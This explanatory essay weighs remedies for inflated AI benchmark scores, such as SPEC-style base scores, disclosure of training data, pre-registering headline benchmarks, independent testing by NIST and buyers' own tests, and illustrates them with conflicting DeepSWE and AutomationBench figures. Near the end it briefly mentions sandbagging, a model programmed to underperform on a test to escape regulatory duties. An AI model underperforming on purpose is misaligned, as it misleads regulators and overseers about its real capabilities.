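The experiments with Olmo 3 suggest what such a test might look like. Practice on rewritten MBPP problems would pass, because it also helped on HumanEval, while practice on MuSR puzzles would fail. But HumanEval is also a benchmark, and the proper equivalent of SPEC's independent program would be work that customers bring to the model. Such work is hard to score, which is one reason people use benchmarks.

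SPEC also lets vendors try many combinations of compiler settings and keep the one with the best score. Choosing a data mixture by its benchmark results is much the same practice, so a ban copied from SPEC wouldn't stop it.

Some other rules would transfer more easily. Benchmark organisers could require that customers can use the exact model that earned the score, as the arena now does. They could also require a base score, obtained with one model and one general set of instructions for every test, and list specially tuned results separately. That would rule out using different models for different benchmarks, as Yann LeCun said Meta's Llama 4 team did. The TPC's standard of proof would be useful too, because outsiders can rarely show what a developer intended.

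The rules of hardware benchmarks are also easier to enforce. SPEC's licence covers every result a tester makes public, and companies may use the MLPerf name only if they follow the rules. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to describe as "unverified" any result that MLCommons hasn't reviewed. By contrast, anyone can download MMLU, run it however they like and advertise the score.

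The creators of new AI benchmarks could write stricter licences, but these might silence critics as well as people boasting about their scores. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results from its AI safety benchmark, which would seem to include a researcher whose result contradicted an official one. The TPC has a milder rule for tests derived from its benchmarks, allowing people to publish the results if they add a notice that these aren't comparable with official ones.

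### Disclosing training data and discarded results

Developers could disclose which training data they chose or made with particular kinds of test in mind, and benchmark organisers could require this disclosure before listing a model. The Allen Institute disclosed this in great detail for Olmo 3, and OpenAI disclosed some of this for GPT-4, but most developers disclose little.

A developer that publishes its recipe shows rivals what works, which is probably a bigger drawback than the work of writing the report. As a compromise drawing on MLPerf's audits, an auditor could inspect the data under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only a short statement.

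Readers who know that a model was trained on 600,000 mathematics problems still can't tell how many points to subtract from its score. It would help more if the developer also reported, for example, that a smaller model scored 12 points lower on GSM8K and 3 points lower on customers' own mathematics questions when trained without those problems. Disclosure wouldn't stop developers from training this way, but it would make a high score less impressive when most of it came from such training.

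Leaderboard operators could also publish every submission, including those that developers withdraw. Neither Arena nor MLPerf does this. Arena lets developers withdraw private variants, and MLPerf lets companies withdraw results until shortly before publication. Both may fear that fewer companies would take part if every poor result became public, and Arena would also risk losing revenue.

Publishing the number of variants tested would be much easier. Readers who knew that a developer had chosen the best of 27 variants could at least allow for some luck in the score. But a leaderboard operator can count only the tests it runs itself, not a developer's private attempts at a benchmark whose questions and answers are public.

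### Naming the headline benchmarks in advance

A developer could name the benchmarks it will put in its launch announcement before it sees the results. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, a developer has a 99% chance of finding five that its model won, but only a 3% chance of winning all five if it has to name them beforehand. Medical journals apply the same idea by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients.

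Hardware benchmarks suggest that a fixed list of tests helps. To publish a SPEC base score, a vendor has to run every program in the suite, including those on which it does badly. MLPerf lets companies choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places in the round that MLCommons published on 1 April 2026, using different models, configurations and scenarios. The results were only partly comparable, even though MLPerf had reviewed them.

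Any developer could adopt this norm easily and would risk little more than embarrassment. The Allen Institute did something similar when it set four benchmarks aside until Olmo 3's release. But if a company names its headline benchmarks a year ahead, its engineers know exactly which tests to optimise for. It would be better to name them after training ends and before testing begins, though outsiders would have to trust that the company had followed that order.

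### Four DeepSWE scores in one week

The launches of early September 2026 show why developers should report how they ran a test. Within days, the developers of four new models published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Fable 5.1 67.4%.

Marie points out that these figures did not come from one controlled experiment. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's tables repeated whole rows of figures from Anthropic's announcement, which strongly suggests that it had copied them. The tables also disagreed sharply about existing models:

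| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The two companies agreed on which model was better at AutomationBench, but Meta's scores were about twice as high. Marie thinks differences this large must come from the benchmark version, the tools, the budgets, the scoring or some combination. The agent software around a model can matter a great deal. One such system, SWE-agent, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model, which is more than the gap between Muse Spark and Fable on DeepSWE.

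Marie doesn't object to companies quoting each other's published scores. The comparison becomes unfair when a company carefully tunes the setup for its own new model but uses older results or lower settings for its rivals.

The number of attempts matters just as much. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any one attempt will score 50% if it gets a single attempt, but 94% if the tester allows four independent attempts and counts any success.

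Developers could report the tools, time limits, spending and number of attempts almost immediately, because they already know them. Google and Meta published notes on their methods, which let Marie trace some of the borrowed scores. Even with full reporting, a developer could still spend months tuning its agent software to one benchmark. SPEC's pair of scores would help here too, with organisers publishing a base result for each model using a common agent and a separate result using the developer's own.

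### Independent testing

An independent tester can run every model under the same conditions and publish results that a developer would leave out. Vals AI and Epoch AI already do this for some benchmarks. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a public programme in which it offers to test models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST (2026) promises the same data, metrics and scoring for all participants.

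NIST's evaluation programme is small so far. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it began by testing models that interpret images on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and accepted only a few outside models in its first phase. NIST warned against assuming that results on so few tasks would predict performance elsewhere, and it does not endorse the products it tests. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

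Sceptics point out that independent testers depend on access and money. A tester that criticises a company may lose early access to its next model. Arena earns money from developers it ranks, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. A public agency doesn't need money from the companies it tests, but it still needs a government budget and the companies' cooperation.

Vendors pay for TPC audits too, yet Shanley considers those audits very effective. One difference is that rivals can read the full disclosure report and challenge a TPC result even after the audit, and the council can remove the result. If a developer pays for a test of its closed model and the questions stay secret, rivals have much less to check.

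Independent testing can deal with uneven conditions and hidden failures, but it does little about training on the test task, because a model trained this way will also score well when somebody else runs the test.

### Closing a leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard. It tested models with downloadable weights on its own computers, under the same conditions. In June 2024 it switched to harder benchmarks because the leading models' scores on the old ones had become too close to tell the models apart. In March 2025 it closed the leaderboard. Its staff said the tests were becoming obsolete and the ranking could encourage people to pursue improvements that no longer mattered.

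Closing the leaderboard removed a poor target, but it also ended a free test that treated small developers and large ones alike. Developers still had the same reasons to seek a high rank elsewhere. An operator can stop its own ranking, but others can usually keep using the benchmark, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

Organisations that benchmark hardware routinely retire old tests. SPEC's policies include a section on retirement, and its 2026 processor benchmarks succeeded a set from 2017. MLPerf starts reviewing which tests to add or remove about six months before each round. AI leaderboards could announce in advance when they will close, for instance once the top five models are within the margin of error. Readers would lose some long-term comparisons, and somebody would have to pay for a replacement.

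### Buyers' own tests

The TPC advises customers to test systems on their own applications rather than rely on TPC-C for critical purchases. Buyers of AI can do the same. An insurer might take 100 old claims letters, have each model draft a reply, and ask experienced staff to mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

A test of this size can't separate models of similar ability. If both models succeed about 80% of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, assuming independent results. The insurer could easily miss a true gap of 4 points but would probably notice one of 15. That precision is enough for many purchases, since price or speed may matter more than a 4-point difference.

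The main drawback is the staff time the buyer has to spend each time it considers a new model. Large companies can spare this time more easily than a shop with three employees, though small firms could share a test through a trade association. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own needs, in place of one-size-fits-all tests.

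Private tests by buyers weaken the incentive more directly than disclosure does. If thousands of buyers each use different tasks and publish no ranking, a developer gains little by moving from second place to first on a public leaderboard, and more by improving its model for the kinds of work buyers bring. Developers can still prepare for common types of task, but that helps buyers too. Private tests weaken the incentive less if buyers use a public leaderboard to decide which models to test. If they test only the top three, the developer in fourth place still has good reason to climb the leaderboard.

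### What public bodies say and require

Official guidance on benchmarks is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026 NIST's AI centre released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre hoped that buyers as well as developers would use it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

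NIST's *New Report* announces another publication, AI 800-3, on using statistical models to draw sounder conclusions from benchmark results. The centre, now abbreviated CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was still issuing drafts for comment in November.

An international network of government institutes produced its own guidance in July 2026. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to run automated evaluations but not how to interpret the results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, so it offers little help with the DeepSWE scores.

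The European Union has gone further by writing benchmarks into law, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper by European Commission researchers, lists the relevant provisions. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks should inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The first two drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI mention benchmarks as one way for developers to assess risk. These provisions concern safety and regulation rather than the scores developers publish when they launch a model.

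Regulation can also lead developers to prefer lower scores, if high scores bring extra legal duties. The Commission researchers cite work showing that developers can program a model to underperform on a test, a practice known as sandbagging. A regulator therefore needs to guard against scores that are too low as well as too high.

General advertising law may cover the most obvious abuses. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which could include inventing a benchmark score. The Act has no specific rules on AI benchmarks, and a table of accurate but carefully selected results would be much harder to challenge.

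### Large companies and sceptical buyers

Strict rules can favour large companies. HammerDB, a free tool for testing databases, exists partly because official audited TPC-C tests are "extremely costly" and complex. A start-up might have a better product but be unable to afford an audit. Established companies may also help write the rules. At MLPerf, submitters can exclude an entry by a two-thirds vote if they think it conflicts with the benchmark's purpose.

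But large companies also benefit when there are few rules. Meta could test dozens of variants in the arena before a launch, which a small laboratory usually can't do. Simple requirements, such as reporting the number of attempts, take a small laboratory very little work. An organiser could reserve expensive audits for models that claim a place near the top, where a false result does the most damage.

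Buyers may already discount the scores, like the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed, so new rules might seem unnecessary. If buyers know that practice usually adds about 5 points, they can subtract 5 from every score and get a fair estimate on average.

That doesn't remove the pressure on developers, however. Suppose two equally good models would each score 80 without practice. One developer practises and reports 85, which buyers read as 80. The other doesn't practise and reports 80, which buyers read as 75. The second developer will probably practise next time unless it can convince buyers, perhaps through an audit or a credible disclosure, that its 80 needs no discount.
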